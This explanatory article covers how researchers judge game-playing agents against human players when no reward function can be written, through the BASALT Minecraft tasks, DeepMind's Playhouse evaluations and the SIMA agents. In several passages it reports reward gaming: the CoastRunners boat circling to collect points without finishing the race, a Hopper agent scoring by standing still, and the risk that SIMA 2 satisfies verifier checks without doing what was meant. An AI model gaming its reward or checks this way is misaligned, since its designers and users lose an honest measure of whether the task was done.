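# Judging learned agents against human players when no reward function can be written

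## Why some tasks have no reward function to score with

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations of its environment, such as the image on a game screen, and chooses actions, such as key presses and mouse movements. Researchers train some agents to carry out tasks in open-ended simulated worlds, where a player could pursue many different goals, and then evaluate how well they perform, often in comparison with human players. In most games, researchers can use the score to measure performance. A task such as building a house that suits the village around it has no score, so researchers have mostly relied on people who watch the agent, or play alongside it, and judge what it did.

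### How an agent normally gets a score

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to the end or the time limit. A reward function is a program that returns a numerical score for how well the agent did the task, based on what happened in the environment. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives this score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. Researchers then use the same function to evaluate the trained agent, averaging its reward over many episodes with fresh starting states. Human players can attempt the same episodes, so their average reward can be compared directly with the agent's.

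Some tasks are easy to score with a reward function, even in Minecraft, an open-ended game where players dig up, gather and place blocks. Making a diamond shovel requires a known sequence of materials and tools, so a program can reward the agent each time it obtains the next item. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a collection of Minecraft recordings and human judgements, covers four tasks that have no reward function. It also includes a shovel task of this kind so that researchers can test ideas quickly.

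An agent can also learn without any reward. Imitation learning trains it to reproduce human behaviour from recordings called demonstrations. In BEDD, a demonstration is a sequence of pairs, twenty for each second of play. Each pair holds the image on the player's screen and the player's key presses and mouse movements at that instant. BEDD contains 361 hours of demonstrations, or about 26 million pairs.

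The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats these pairs as a prediction problem: given what the player has seen so far, what does the player do next? Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, trained an agent to make this quantity small:

loss = −(1/B) Σₙ Σₜ ln π(aₙ,ₜ | oₙ,≤ₜ)

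Here π is the probability the agent assigns to a, the action the human took at time t of recording n, given the observations o up to that time. B is the number of recordings in the batch. The loss is zero if the agent assigns probability 1 to every human action, and it rises as those probabilities fall.

This loss can't reliably stand in for the missing score, because it weights every instant equally and success may depend on one or two of them. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, described a cloned agent whose task was to make a waterfall. It learned to walk up to waterfalls but did not typically create one, presumably because emptying the water bucket is a tiny fraction of the human players' recorded actions.

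### A score that misses the intent

Even when a task has a reward function, it may not measure what people want the agent to do. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made well known. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. An agent trained on those points found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

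DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and noted that such rewards can change which strategy is best. If the game had instead added points for each gain in distance along the course and subtracted them for each loss, a boat that circled back to its starting point would have earned nothing overall. But the targets gave points again each time they reappeared, so a boat could keep scoring by going in circles.

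That 20 percent matters when comparing agents with people, because the agent beat the humans on points without taking part in the race. A human baseline, which is the score human players get under stated conditions, is only as good as the measure used for scoring.

### Trying to score a house

The house-building task is a harder case. The paid players who recorded demonstrations for it were told to build a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place such as beside the path, without harming the village. They did not have to copy an existing house exactly, and the organisers preferred slight deviations within the same style.

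It is hard to write a reward function for building a house in the style of a village, because many different houses are acceptable and no template covers them all. A programmer could define "house" as an enclosed space with walls, a roof and a doorway, but a cupboard could also meet that definition. "Style" is harder to define, because village buildings vary with the landscape in which the game places them. A program could compare the mix of materials in the new building with the mix in the old ones, but then a shapeless heap of the right planks and stones would get full marks. If it compared shapes block by block, an exact copy would score highest, which is not what the organisers most wanted.

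The agent must also avoid causing harm. The instructions gave examples such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. But they also allowed players to reshape the ground to make room, so digging up a block of earth is ordinary preparation in some places and damage in others, such as a wheat field. Milani and colleagues note that a designer who wants to specify a task precisely in code has to list all the potential outcomes, or constraints on them, beforehand. A person watching the episode can instead recognise a problem when it happens.

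Finally, a reward function has to specify how to weigh these criteria against each other. People can judge whether a handsome house whose construction destroyed a village fence is better than an ugly one that did no damage, without being able to state in general how much damage a better-looking house would justify.

This suggests that each patch to a scoring program for houses will need another patch, though it doesn't prove that such a program is impossible. Similar problems appear in BEDD with a much easier task, finding a cave. BEDD counted a demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode by hand, instead of dying or running out of time, and 93 percent of the cave recordings met that rule. One of them ended in under two seconds, probably through a misclick. The rule also fails 67 recordings in which the player found a cave but kept exploring without ending the episode. These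 errors occurred even though the players were cooperative and had no incentive to exploit the rule.

### Minecraft and the four BASALT tasks

The house and the waterfall both come from MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a competition held in 2021 and 2022. Entrants received short English descriptions of four tasks and a set of demonstrations, but no reward function, and had to submit a trained agent for each task. Human raters then watched pairs of videos and said which agent had done better.

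| Task | Start and supplies | What the player must do | Time limit for the recorded humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Open plains | Find a naturally generated cave | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountains; water buckets and tools for getting about | Create a waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village; building materials and food that attracts animals | Build a pen next to a house and bring in two animals of the same kind | 5 minutes |
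| BuildVillageHouse | A village; materials for several styles of house | Build a new house in the village's style without harming the village | 12 minutes |

Shah and colleagues deliberately made taste part of the waterfall task by telling entrants that raters would consider both whether a waterfall existed and how pleasing the agent's picture of it was. Minecraft has no camera, so in the 2021 competition the agent took the picture by throwing a snowball. In the later benchmark it ends the episode instead, and its last view is the picture. FindCave involves little taste, because its goal is close to a plain fact about where the player is standing. The organisers meant it to be the easiest of the four tasks.

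### The Playhouse: a setter and a solver

The same difficulty arose in DeepMind's studies, which used a simulated home with furniture, toys and household objects in random arrangements. The 2020 version was a set of rooms called the Playroom, and a larger, multi-room version called the Playhouse followed a year later. Two players share the home, each controlling a virtual robot that can move about, handle objects and type messages.

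*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) gave the two players different roles. The setter receives a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", then looks around the room and makes up a specific instruction that fits what is there. The solver tries to carry it out. Pairs of people first played both roles to produce demonstrations. A trained agent could then replace the solver, while a person played the setter and afterwards marked whether the interaction had succeeded.

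Many of these instructions are simple, and a programmer could write a passable check for any one of them. But the 2020 recordings contain 320,144 different setter messages, each in effect its own task, and nobody knew in advance what the setters would type. Even a simple instruction can be hard to check. In one recorded episode, the setter faces a red toy aeroplane and asks the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver goes to the table, finds a blue keyboard beside it and lifts that. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard fits the words, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane. A script with the aeroplane stored as the right answer would have marked the episode as a failure.

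Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues found more cases when they wrote scripted checks for a few standard instructions. If the question is what colour something is, "blue", "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all be fair answers. If the instruction is to lift something, it is unclear how high is high enough, especially if the object is a table.

Human judgement can replace the missing reward function in evaluating an agent. It is much less practical as the only source of reward during training, which is the main reason these agents learned by imitation. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human judge has to watch about a thousand attempts before seeing a success. Until then every verdict is the same, so the verdicts give the agent no information to learn from. The 2020 paper therefore proposed training agents to imitate people first and using human feedback once they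 already get a fair share of their tasks right.

### The argument for tasks that no program can judge

The Playhouse had no reward function because people could say whatever they liked. The BASALT organisers deliberately chose tasks that lacked one. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah gave two criteria for a realistic task: its reward function should be hard to write, and there should be many other goals the agent could have pursued in the same world.

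Because the organisers chose tasks without reward functions, they could not score them automatically, and human judgement became the standard. An automatic evaluation is a program that takes an episode and returns a number, so it is itself a reward function. If the organisers had written a program that could tell good houses from bad ones, an entrant could have trained an agent on it directly, and the competition would no longer have tested learning from people.

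The second criterion explains the choice of Minecraft. In Pong, a player either returns the ball or loses the point, so the goal is obvious from the game. Shah also mentioned Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should learn to move forward. Because staying upright also earns reward, a Hopper agent trained to stand still gets 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's total according to the competition proposal. An agent could therefore appear to have learned fairly well without learning anything about what its designers wanted.

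Entrants could still try to write a reward function. The only firm restriction was that they could not extract hidden information from the Minecraft simulator, such as whether the agent is in a village. The organisers set this rule because such information can't be read out directly in the real world.

A reader of the newsletter objected that a program could reasonably check some parts of the tasks, leaving people to judge only matters like the beauty of the waterfall. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft but said it would defeat the purpose, since any automated check could become an automated reward. He also granted that the ban on hidden information would have let the organisers score agents with a program that read the simulator's internal state, which entrants could not see. They had considered this but had not thought of tasks they liked as much.

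The reply works as a defence of the competition, but it is weaker as a general claim about measurement, because a check that is bad to train on can still be useful for judging agents that never trained on it. DeepMind's researchers used their scripted checks this way, to follow an agent's progress and never as reward. The BEDD paper likewise suggested watching simple counts, such as how often an agent presses the button that places blocks, but warned against optimising them because an agent could easily exploit them. So when there is no safe reward function, some automatic measures can still help, but none can be trusted on its own.

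The competition results also give some evidence of how hard it was to write a program to score the tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team, KAIROS, trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labelled pictures. A hand-written rule then ended the FindCave episode whenever the classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave. Together, the classifier and rule are most of an automatic check for FindCave, using only screen images. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 winner, GoUp, also combined hand-written scripts with trained recognisers. Shah had predicted, when another reader pressed him, that hand-written rules would not be enough without a great deal of work. In those two years, the best entries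 used such rules, but their agents still fell well short of human players, and nobody came close to writing a program that could judge the house.

### Three questions an evaluation may ask

Once people do the judging, somebody has to decide what to ask them, and there are at least three different questions.

1. Did the agent do the task?
2. Did it do the task as well as people do?
3. Does it behave like a person?

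An agent can complete a task without doing it as well as an experienced player or behaving like a human, and it can behave like a human without completing the task. Two agents may both build an acceptable house when any experienced player would have built a better one. An agent that walks around the mountains and stops at a view could pass for a human player, but if it never empties its bucket, it has failed to make a waterfall. A scripted agent might build a faultless house using movements no human would make.

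In 2021, the BASALT organisers gave a separate prize for the most human-like behaviour. Raters compared the same kind of videos as for the main prize but answered a different question. KAIROS won both prizes, so the qualities they reward may well go together in practice, though one shared winner is weak evidence.

The first two questions are easier to mix up, and the 2021 Playhouse paper does so. Its abstract reports that the agent interacts successfully with humans 75 percent of the time. The results section gives a success rate of just over 70 percent, which answers the first question, and explains that this is 75 percent of the rate human solvers achieved in the same position, which answers the second. That would put the human solvers' rate somewhere above 90 percent.

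## Rating each episode as a success or a failure

A success rating is a judgement that one episode, or one instruction within it, succeeded or failed. An agent's score is the share of successes, such as the 70 percent in the 2021 paper. The score is hard to interpret without knowing who chose the tasks and whether the agents being compared faced the same ones. Between 2020 and 2025, DeepMind's researchers changed their procedure several times, mainly to get more control over the tasks and to reduce the hours people spent on each agent.

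### Live sessions in the Playhouse

In interactive evaluation, a person plays the setter and gives live instructions to the agent, which plays the solver. The conditions are nearly the same as when two people recorded the demonstrations. For MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), the agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the setter also rated each interaction as a success or a failure after it ended. The setters did not search for weaknesses or try to lure the agent into bad behaviour, so the success rate applies to cooperative use.

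In the live sessions of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the setter ended the episode once they decided that the agent had solved the task or was certain to fail, and other people later rated the recording. They rated 27,895 live episodes across four agents. Who rates an episode matters when the instruction is ambiguous, because an outside rater can only infer from the words which object the setter meant. For example, the setter who presumably meant the toy aeroplane might have failed the solver for lifting the keyboard.

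Live sessions take a lot of time. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) reports about 2,200 episodes per agent, each lasting five minutes and containing 3.5 instructions on average. That comes to roughly 183 hours of play and 7,700 instructions per agent. The setter can't fast-forward, and the agent has to respond in real time. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at about half of real-time speed, and the largest, with 165 million parameters, was too slow for live sessions.

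Researchers also control very little in these sessions. They write the prompts but can't anticipate how setters will interpret them, and scores vary between setters and between sessions with the same setter. DeepMind still treated interactive evaluation as the gold standard because it comes closest to the agents' purpose, which was to cooperate with people. A live setter can answer the agent's questions or take an object the agent hands over.

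### Setters adapt to the agent

A less obvious problem is that the setters' instructions depend on the agent. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. It doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that setters are there to cooperate and give three or four instructions in an episode. A setter who sees the agent fail to put one object on top of another would then be likely to ask for something simpler next.

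To see what this does to the scores, write the success rate as a weighted average:

score = Σₖ qₖ pₖ

Here k indexes the kinds of instruction, pₖ is the agent's success rate on kind k, and qₖ is the share of its instructions of that kind. Two agents' scores are comparable if both have the same shares qₖ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak agent succeeds at 80 percent of easy instructions and 20 percent of hard ones, while a strong agent succeeds at 90 and 60 percent. If setters gave both agents an even mix, the scores would be 50 and 75. If four-fifths of the weak agent's instructions were easy and the strong agent's mix stayed even, the weak agent would score 68, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to 7.

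Live scores will tend to understate progress because setters give better agents harder instructions. If setters also adapt to human solvers, humans get the hardest instructions of all, which lowers the human success rate and makes the agent look closer to it. MIA's 75 percent of the human rate could therefore be somewhat too high, though nobody has published the size of the effect.

Researchers could score each category of instruction separately and then combine the scores with fixed weights. This would correct for setters who switch from positioning objects to lifting them, but not for a setter who still asks the agent to lift something and picks the nearest, most obvious object.

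### Replaying the setter and rating the recording

Replaying a recorded setter removes the drift, because a recording can't react to the agent. DeepMind had already done this in 2020. The researchers took two-person episodes that they had kept out of training, replayed everything the human setter typed and did, and let the agent act as solver. They could generate the new episodes in large batches, much faster than real time.

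Raters then watched each recording in an interface that let them skip backwards and forwards. They marked the episode as successful or unsuccessful and, if it was successful, marked the moment it first succeeded. Rating an episode this way is usually much quicker than playing through it, and the researchers collected on the order of 10,000 rated episodes for each agent. They weighted the prompts by their frequency in the human recordings, so every agent's score reflected the same mix of tasks.

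The raters also judged agents as setters. The researchers placed each agent in the room with a dummy solver that did nothing, and raters decided whether the agent's instruction fitted both the prompt and what the agent had seen up to that point. An agent that typed nothing failed. In another test, the same agent played both roles, and an episode counted as a joint success only if raters passed both the setter and the solver.

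| Agent | Success as solver | Joint success in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, without vision | 2.3% | |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| With auxiliary objectives | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| With interactive training as well | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| With setter replay during training as well | 57.0% | 39.6% |

The auxiliary objectives are extra training tasks, such as telling whether an image and an instruction belong together. In interactive training, two copies of the agent play together, and a learned discriminator rewards the solver when its behaviour looks like a human's. With setter replay, half of these episodes use a recorded human setter.

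People passed in more than 90 percent of episodes in either role. Agents generally did better as setters than as solvers, partly because a setter can sometimes succeed without looking. The agent without vision gave a valid instruction 17.8 percent of the time but succeeded as a solver only 2.3 percent of the time. If the best agent carried out its own valid instructions as often as it carried out people's, the joint figure suggests that it succeeded as a setter about 69 percent of the time.

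The best agent's lead is unlikely to have come from familiarity with replayed setters, although it had practised with one and the offline test also used one. In live sessions, with a person as setter, raters passed the agent in 59.0 percent of episodes, compared with 57.0 percent with a recording, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. The researchers suggested that live setters may have helped by staying out of the agent's way, whereas a replayed setter sometimes walks into the scene or disturbs an object the agent needs.

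The human figure comes from ordinary recordings of two people, in which the setter could respond to the solver. The agents' offline figure comes from a harder test, but that difference explains only about two points of the gap of more than thirty, judging by how much the best agent gained in live sessions.

The researchers dropped the prompts "hand me" and "do two things in a row" because both need a setter who responds, which replay can't provide. Replay also doesn't ensure that agents are in the same situation when an instruction arrives. Human setters took 26 seconds on average to look around and type an instruction, and the solver can move during that time. Two agents could therefore be in different rooms when they receive the same instruction, or one could have knocked something over.

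### The Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite (STS) removes this last difference by replaying the solver's actions too. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes the following procedure.

1. Researchers choose scenarios from recordings of two people. The first version had 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes/no questions, with ten scenarios in each. They came from a month of recordings that the agents had not trained on.
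2. The simulator replays the start of a recording. During this context period the agent receives the human solver's observations, and the simulator forces its actions to match the human's.
3. At a fixed takeover point, for instance when the setter has just given the instruction, the agent takes control. It acts on its own for a set length of time.
4. The simulator repeats this ten times for each scenario, giving 1,600 recorded continuations per agent.
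5. Raters watch each continuation and place a single marker at the first success or the first failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the continuation counts as a failure.

The agent's score is the percentage of continuations that succeeded. In one scenario the instruction is to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". A successful agent picks up the pillow and touches the correct candle with it. One agent failed because it picked up the yellow candle and touched it against a nearby cushion. The score counts this only as a failure, but a researcher could see from the video that the agent had handled the objects competently and misunderstood the sentence.

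The single marker also makes the test stricter. Without the rule about the first failure, an agent asked to lift the blue duck could succeed by lifting every toy in the room until it reached the right one.

Every agent starts a given scenario from the same position, with the same objects around it and the same history. It attempts each scenario ten times because it samples its actions from probabilities and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating the scenario averages out this noise and shows how consistent the agent is. The markers also show how long each success took, and many of the better agents were faster in the scenarios they passed.

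The 1,600 continuations give a precise score for these particular scenarios. If they were all independent, a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of √(0.25/1600), or about 1.3 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger if the score is meant to describe Playhouse instructions in general, because the continuations are ten attempts at each of 160 scenarios. In the extreme case, all ten attempts at a scenario have the same result, so there are effectively 160 observations and the standard error is √(0.25/160), or about 4 points.

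Separate scores for each category of task make the overall score easier to interpret. An agent that DeepMind trained without vision did reasonably well at answering questions, presumably because it had learned which answers were common and many questions allow only "yes" or "no". It failed almost completely at following instructions, where guessing doesn't help. The overall score counts a lucky answer the same as an informed one, and the researchers left a correction for guessing to future work. Most of their agents were also bad at arranging objects, which the overall score alone would have hidden.

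### What the suite saves

The STS took less than a sixth of the human hours that interactive evaluation did. If live play takes 183 hours per agent, rating takes about 30. DeepMind could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents each month with 25 percent fewer people. It also tested the agent that was too slow for live sessions, because raters watch recordings and don't have to wait for the agent to act.

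The researchers attribute the saving to skipping through a video taking less time than thinking of an instruction and watching the agent carry it out. The smaller number of verdicts probably matters at least as much. If setters judge every instruction, a live evaluation produces about 7,700 verdicts per agent, nearly five times as many as the suite. DeepMind needed fewer verdicts with the suite because all agents face the same scenarios, so differences in the tasks no longer add noise to the comparison.

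Choosing the scenarios also takes work, though only once per version of the suite. Some categories matched the prompts in the existing recordings, so the researchers could filter for candidates. For others they had to search the recordings more intensively. They judged by intuition which scenarios were easy or hard, and included easy ones so that the suite could distinguish between weak agents.

A fixed suite can still become less useful with repeated use. DeepMind evaluated more than 500 agents on it and reported a 24 percent improvement in the score. When developers pick the best of 500 agents on the same 160 scenarios, that agent will tend to score lower on new scenarios, even if no agent trained on the original 160. Progress may also be uneven. An agent might go from 40 to 60 percent by mastering the scenarios of medium difficulty, then stall because the remaining ones are much harder.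 The researchers proposed releasing new versions of the suite with added scenarios while still scoring agents on the old ones.

### What a replayed context leaves out

To hand over control in the middle of an episode, the simulator has to restore the world to exactly the state it had in the recording, including the position of every object. DeepMind could do this because it had built the Playhouse, but the mechanism took substantial engineering work as the environment grew more complex. The researchers thought it would probably be impractical outside simulation. Other groups could not use the suite because DeepMind had not released its environments, recordings or rating tools.

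From the takeover point, the simulator also makes the setter stand still and type nothing. The recorded setter's later actions were responses to a human solver, so they would rarely make sense once the agent does something different. As a result, the agent can't have a conversation with the setter or hand it an object. For example, an agent that sensibly asks which of two red balls the setter means will get no reply.

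The researchers suggested splitting a recorded conversation into several scenarios, each of which tests the agent's next reply. But they doubted this would realistically test a whole conversation. The replay returns the agent to the recorded human conversation before each reply, so the agent never has to recover from its own earlier mistake. Another option was to let a trained agent play the setter after the takeover, but then a failure could be the fault of either agent.

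The STS ranked agents in much the same order as live sessions did, which supports using it for routine comparisons during development. This agreement isn't evidence about the abilities that the STS doesn't test because its setter is silent.

### SIMA and three kinds of check

Commercial video games don't offer the access the STS requires. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent), which plays several such games using the screen, keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly by behavioural cloning and mostly follows instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) presented a successor, built on Google's Gemini model, that can also hold a conversation and follow longer instructions.

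A task in these games consists of a saved game and an instruction. The researchers collected saved games from expert players and wrote scripts that start the game, go through its menu and load the right file. This gives agents roughly the same starting point, but exact states are difficult to restore in commercial games. These games also load more slowly than research environments, which lengthens each attempt.

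A good starting point lets the agent carry out any of several instructions. If the screen shows a knife, a carrot and a cutting board, an agent may cut the carrot without reading the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore aimed to test several instructions from the same saved game, so that an agent that ignored them would succeed at only some.

The researchers used three kinds of check to decide whether a task had succeeded.

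| Check | What it examines | Where SIMA 2's evaluation used it |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Positions of objects, items collected and other internal facts | Three research environments, including the Playhouse, and a set of Minecraft tasks |
| Screen and inputs | Text on the screen, colours of pixels, keys and mouse actions | Eight commercial games |
| Human raters | A video of the attempt | Six commercial games |

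Game state is the most reliable way to judge success, but only for tasks that a programmer can define in terms of it. In the 2024 tests, many rooms contained distractors, and an agent failed immediately if it touched one instead of the object in the instruction. The researchers could score the Playhouse automatically in these tests because they selected instructions they could check, such as "lift the green cube". These scores are not comparable with MIA's success rate, which was measured on whatever a setter chose to ask.

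For commercial games, the researchers used optical character recognition, which converts text in an image into text a program can search. In No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, a message appears when the player collects carbon, so a program can look for that message after the instruction "mine carbon". This is cheap and avoids differences of opinion between raters, but it covers only events that produce a message or some other recognisable sign on the screen, which excludes tasks such as making a pile of rocks to mark a spot.

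Human raters judged the remaining tasks. In 2024 the raters had played the relevant game for at least 16 hours, and typically five of them rated each video. *SIMA 2* also reports collecting five independent ratings per video because raters don't always agree. If each rater were wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the five would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Majority voting helps less when the instruction is unclear, because all five raters may misread it in the same way.

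The 2024 raters also marked an episode as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. This strict rule makes it harder to pass by accident, but a player who explores before acting can fail a task they know how to do.

Abi Raad and colleagues used these checks to assemble 1,485 tasks in seven environments, covering nine categories of skill. For the human-rated tasks, they started with common English verbs and added verbs that came up in play. The tasks range from "turn left" to comparing the cost of crafting two items, which requires specialised knowledge of the game.

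### A stricter suite for SIMA 2

For SIMA 2, the researchers made the automatic checks harder to pass. In 2024 an agent could pass a task as soon as the right text appeared, so one flicking through menus might pass by briefly opening the correct one. The new checks require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, where applicable. Some tasks also limit how much the agent may do after finishing, which tests whether it recognises that it is done.

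They also added many multi-step tasks, where the agent receives each new instruction after completing the previous one and must complete them all. These tasks are much harder than any of their individual steps. An agent with an independent 80 percent chance of success at each step completes three in a row only 51 percent of the time.

For these reasons, the original SIMA scores lower on the new suite than it did in its own paper, so its published 2024 figures can't serve as a baseline for SIMA 2. The researchers instead ran both agents on the new suite.

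### Human players in the SIMA tests

The 2024 study compared SIMA with people on tasks from No Man's Sky. Human players succeeded at 60 percent of them, SIMA at 34 percent, and an agent that received no instructions at 11 percent. The last figure is the share of the test an agent could pass without understanding language. SIMA covered 23 of the 49 points between that agent and the human players, a little under half. The human score is low for experienced players doing short tasks, perhaps partly because of the rule against irrelevant actions.

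For SIMA 2, the researchers collected human attempts on the full evaluation suite. In the games the agent had trained on, the players already knew the game from recording training data for the project. They had the same time limits as the agent. On tasks with several steps, they saw all the instructions at the start, whereas the agent received them one at a time. This let the players plan ahead but also required them to keep the whole list in mind, so it isn't clear whom it favoured.

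The time limits greatly affected the human score. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and players often failed because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged, or they couldn't operate the controls fast enough. The researchers therefore reported a second human score without the limits, which they described as an approximate upper bound. Comparing the agent with the time-limited score partly measures how fast people can use the controls. The score without limits better reflects whether people can do the task at all, but they had more time than the agent.

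### Results by game and skill

On average across its training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and nearly as often as the human players. It improved on SIMA in every game on the human-rated tasks and in nearly all environments on the automatically checked tasks. In many games, its success rate was close to that of the human players.

The gap varied more by skill. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at interacting with things in the world, such as using a machine, and at managing objects, but it was further behind at gathering resources and at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a survival game, the player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, then chase the deer if it escapes. People's combat scores rose substantially without the time limit, so the time-limited comparison understates human ability in a category where the agent was weak.

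The human ratings are especially useful for SIMA 2 because part of its training and much of its evaluation used the same general kind of check. After imitating people, it was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where programs verified success. An agent trained this way might learn to satisfy the programs without doing what the instruction meant. The evaluation started from saved games that were not in the training data, which guards against memorising particular situations but not against exploiting a type of check. SIMA 2's improvement over SIMA was about as large when people judged the videos, so exploiting the checks probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

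Gemini's general ability does not explain SIMA 2's results either. Without training on game actions, Gemini Flash-Lite, the smaller model underlying SIMA 2, succeeded at 3.2 percent of the automatically checked tasks. The larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0 percent, despite considerable work on the prompts.

The researchers also tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had not trained on, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a Viking survival game that became available in 2024. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from MineDojo, an existing collection, with 15 seeds for each. A seed is the number that fixes the generated world. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In Minecraft it completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while SIMA completed two. The 26 is a count of the kinds of task SIMA 2 could do, so it does not imply a success rate of 52 percent.

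For a human baseline, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. They counted only first attempts, because new players learn the basic mechanics and the layout of the world within two or three tasks. These players succeeded at roughly 19 percent of a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 percent of 25 ASKA tasks. The researchers concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a person playing the games for the first time.

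The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If each task counts once, the human percentages are 3 successes out of 16 and 8 out of 25, with standard errors of nearly 10 points. The Minecraft comparison is also uneven, because Gemini had learned about the game from its training data, while the human newcomers had only written instructions on the core mechanics and controls. ASKA is a better test in this respect because far less had been written about it.

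*SIMA 2* warns against reading too much into direct comparisons with people. Human players more often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. A longer time limit would therefore help many of the people who failed but do less for an agent that keeps searching in the wrong place.

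## Comparing two episodes side by side

A success rating treats all failed attempts alike, so an animal pen with three sides counts the same as no pen. This is a problem on tasks where nearly every agent fails. Most agents in the BASALT competitions only partly completed their tasks, so the organisers asked raters for pairwise comparisons. For each pair of episodes, a rater judges which is the better attempt at the task or calls a draw. These comparisons can rank agents even when all of them fail, but they don't show whether any agent succeeded.

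### Why the organisers asked for comparisons

In BEDD, Milani and colleagues ask how anyone could score an agent that only partly completes a task without comparing it to something, and how that score could be calibrated against other agents' scores. Suppose raters marked waterfall attempts out of ten. One might give four points to an agent that climbed to a good spot but never emptied its bucket, while another might give it one because there was no water. Both marks are defensible, and they differ because of the raters, not the agent. If each rater sees two videos side by side, a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which is better.

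One rater in 2022 compared two attempts at the waterfall task. The rater wrote that the player on the left couldn't climb the side of a mountain, while the player on the right didn't finish the task but at least seemed to know how to move around. Both attempts would have been rated as failures, but a comparison lets the rater give credit for better movement. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), which describes the agent that came second in 2022, says the rater's job was to indicate which agent solved the task "or which one was closer".

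A comparison shows which agent did better, but not how well either did. An agent that wins every comparison may have built good houses, or it may have placed only a few blocks while its rivals placed none. Shah and colleagues warn that scores computed from comparisons have no meaning outside the group of agents compared, so they are hard to compare with scores from another year.

Human comparisons also let the organisers keep the competition's rules loose, because people judged the result and any method of solving the task counted as progress. Shah and colleagues report that entrants asked them hardly any questions about the rules, unlike in other competitions.

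### How two videos become one verdict

For the 2022 competition, the organisers ran every agent on a fixed set of held-out test seeds and recorded the episodes. Two expert human players, who both co-wrote BEDD, recorded the same tasks on the same seeds. BEDD lists eleven seeds for each task, although the competition's retrospective mentions ten.

Raters always saw two videos from the same seed, so both players started in the same place with the same surroundings. Building a house is easier in a village with flat ground beside its path than in one on a steep slope, so if the seeds differed, raters would partly be comparing the villages rather than the players.

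The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had to pass a short test on Minecraft. When a rater opened the evaluation page, the site picked one of the four tasks at random and showed its description, example videos of good attempts with explanations, and the two videos to compare. The description of the waterfall task was slightly out of date and still mentioned the snowball from the 2021 rules.

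Two kinds of specific question appeared below the videos. Direct questions asked about each player separately, for example whether that player created a waterfall, and the rater could tick the left player, the right player or both. Comparative questions asked which player did better in some respect, and the rater could choose "left", "right", "draw" or "not applicable".

| Task | Direct questions about each player | Comparative questions | Answers per comparison |
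|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Found and entered a cave | Found one fastest; moved efficiently; searched new areas; went to likely areas; noticed caves in view; recognised success | 9 |
| MakeWaterfall | Created a waterfall; ended the video looking at it | Moved efficiently; chose a better location; took a better picture | 7 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Harmed the village; enclosed the pen; penned two animals of one type; penned only one type; included a gate; built next to a house | Chose a better location; searched for animals better; penned them better | 11 |
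| BuildVillageHouse | Harmed the village | Chose a better location; built something more like a house; avoided unnecessary blocks; used suitable blocks; matched the style; built the better-looking house | 9 |

The totals in the last column include two questions asked for every task, which player seemed more human-like and which was better overall. For the second, raters chose left, right or draw and had to justify the choice in at least 100 characters. The 3,049 valid comparisons produced 27,905 answers, all of which BEDD includes along with the videos.

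The direct questions supply some of the information that a comparison leaves out. For the animal pen, they amount to a checklist of the requirements. For the house, the only direct question is about harm to the village. Raters were asked whose structure seemed most like a house, but not whether either player had built one, so the BEDD answers can't provide a success rate for building a house.

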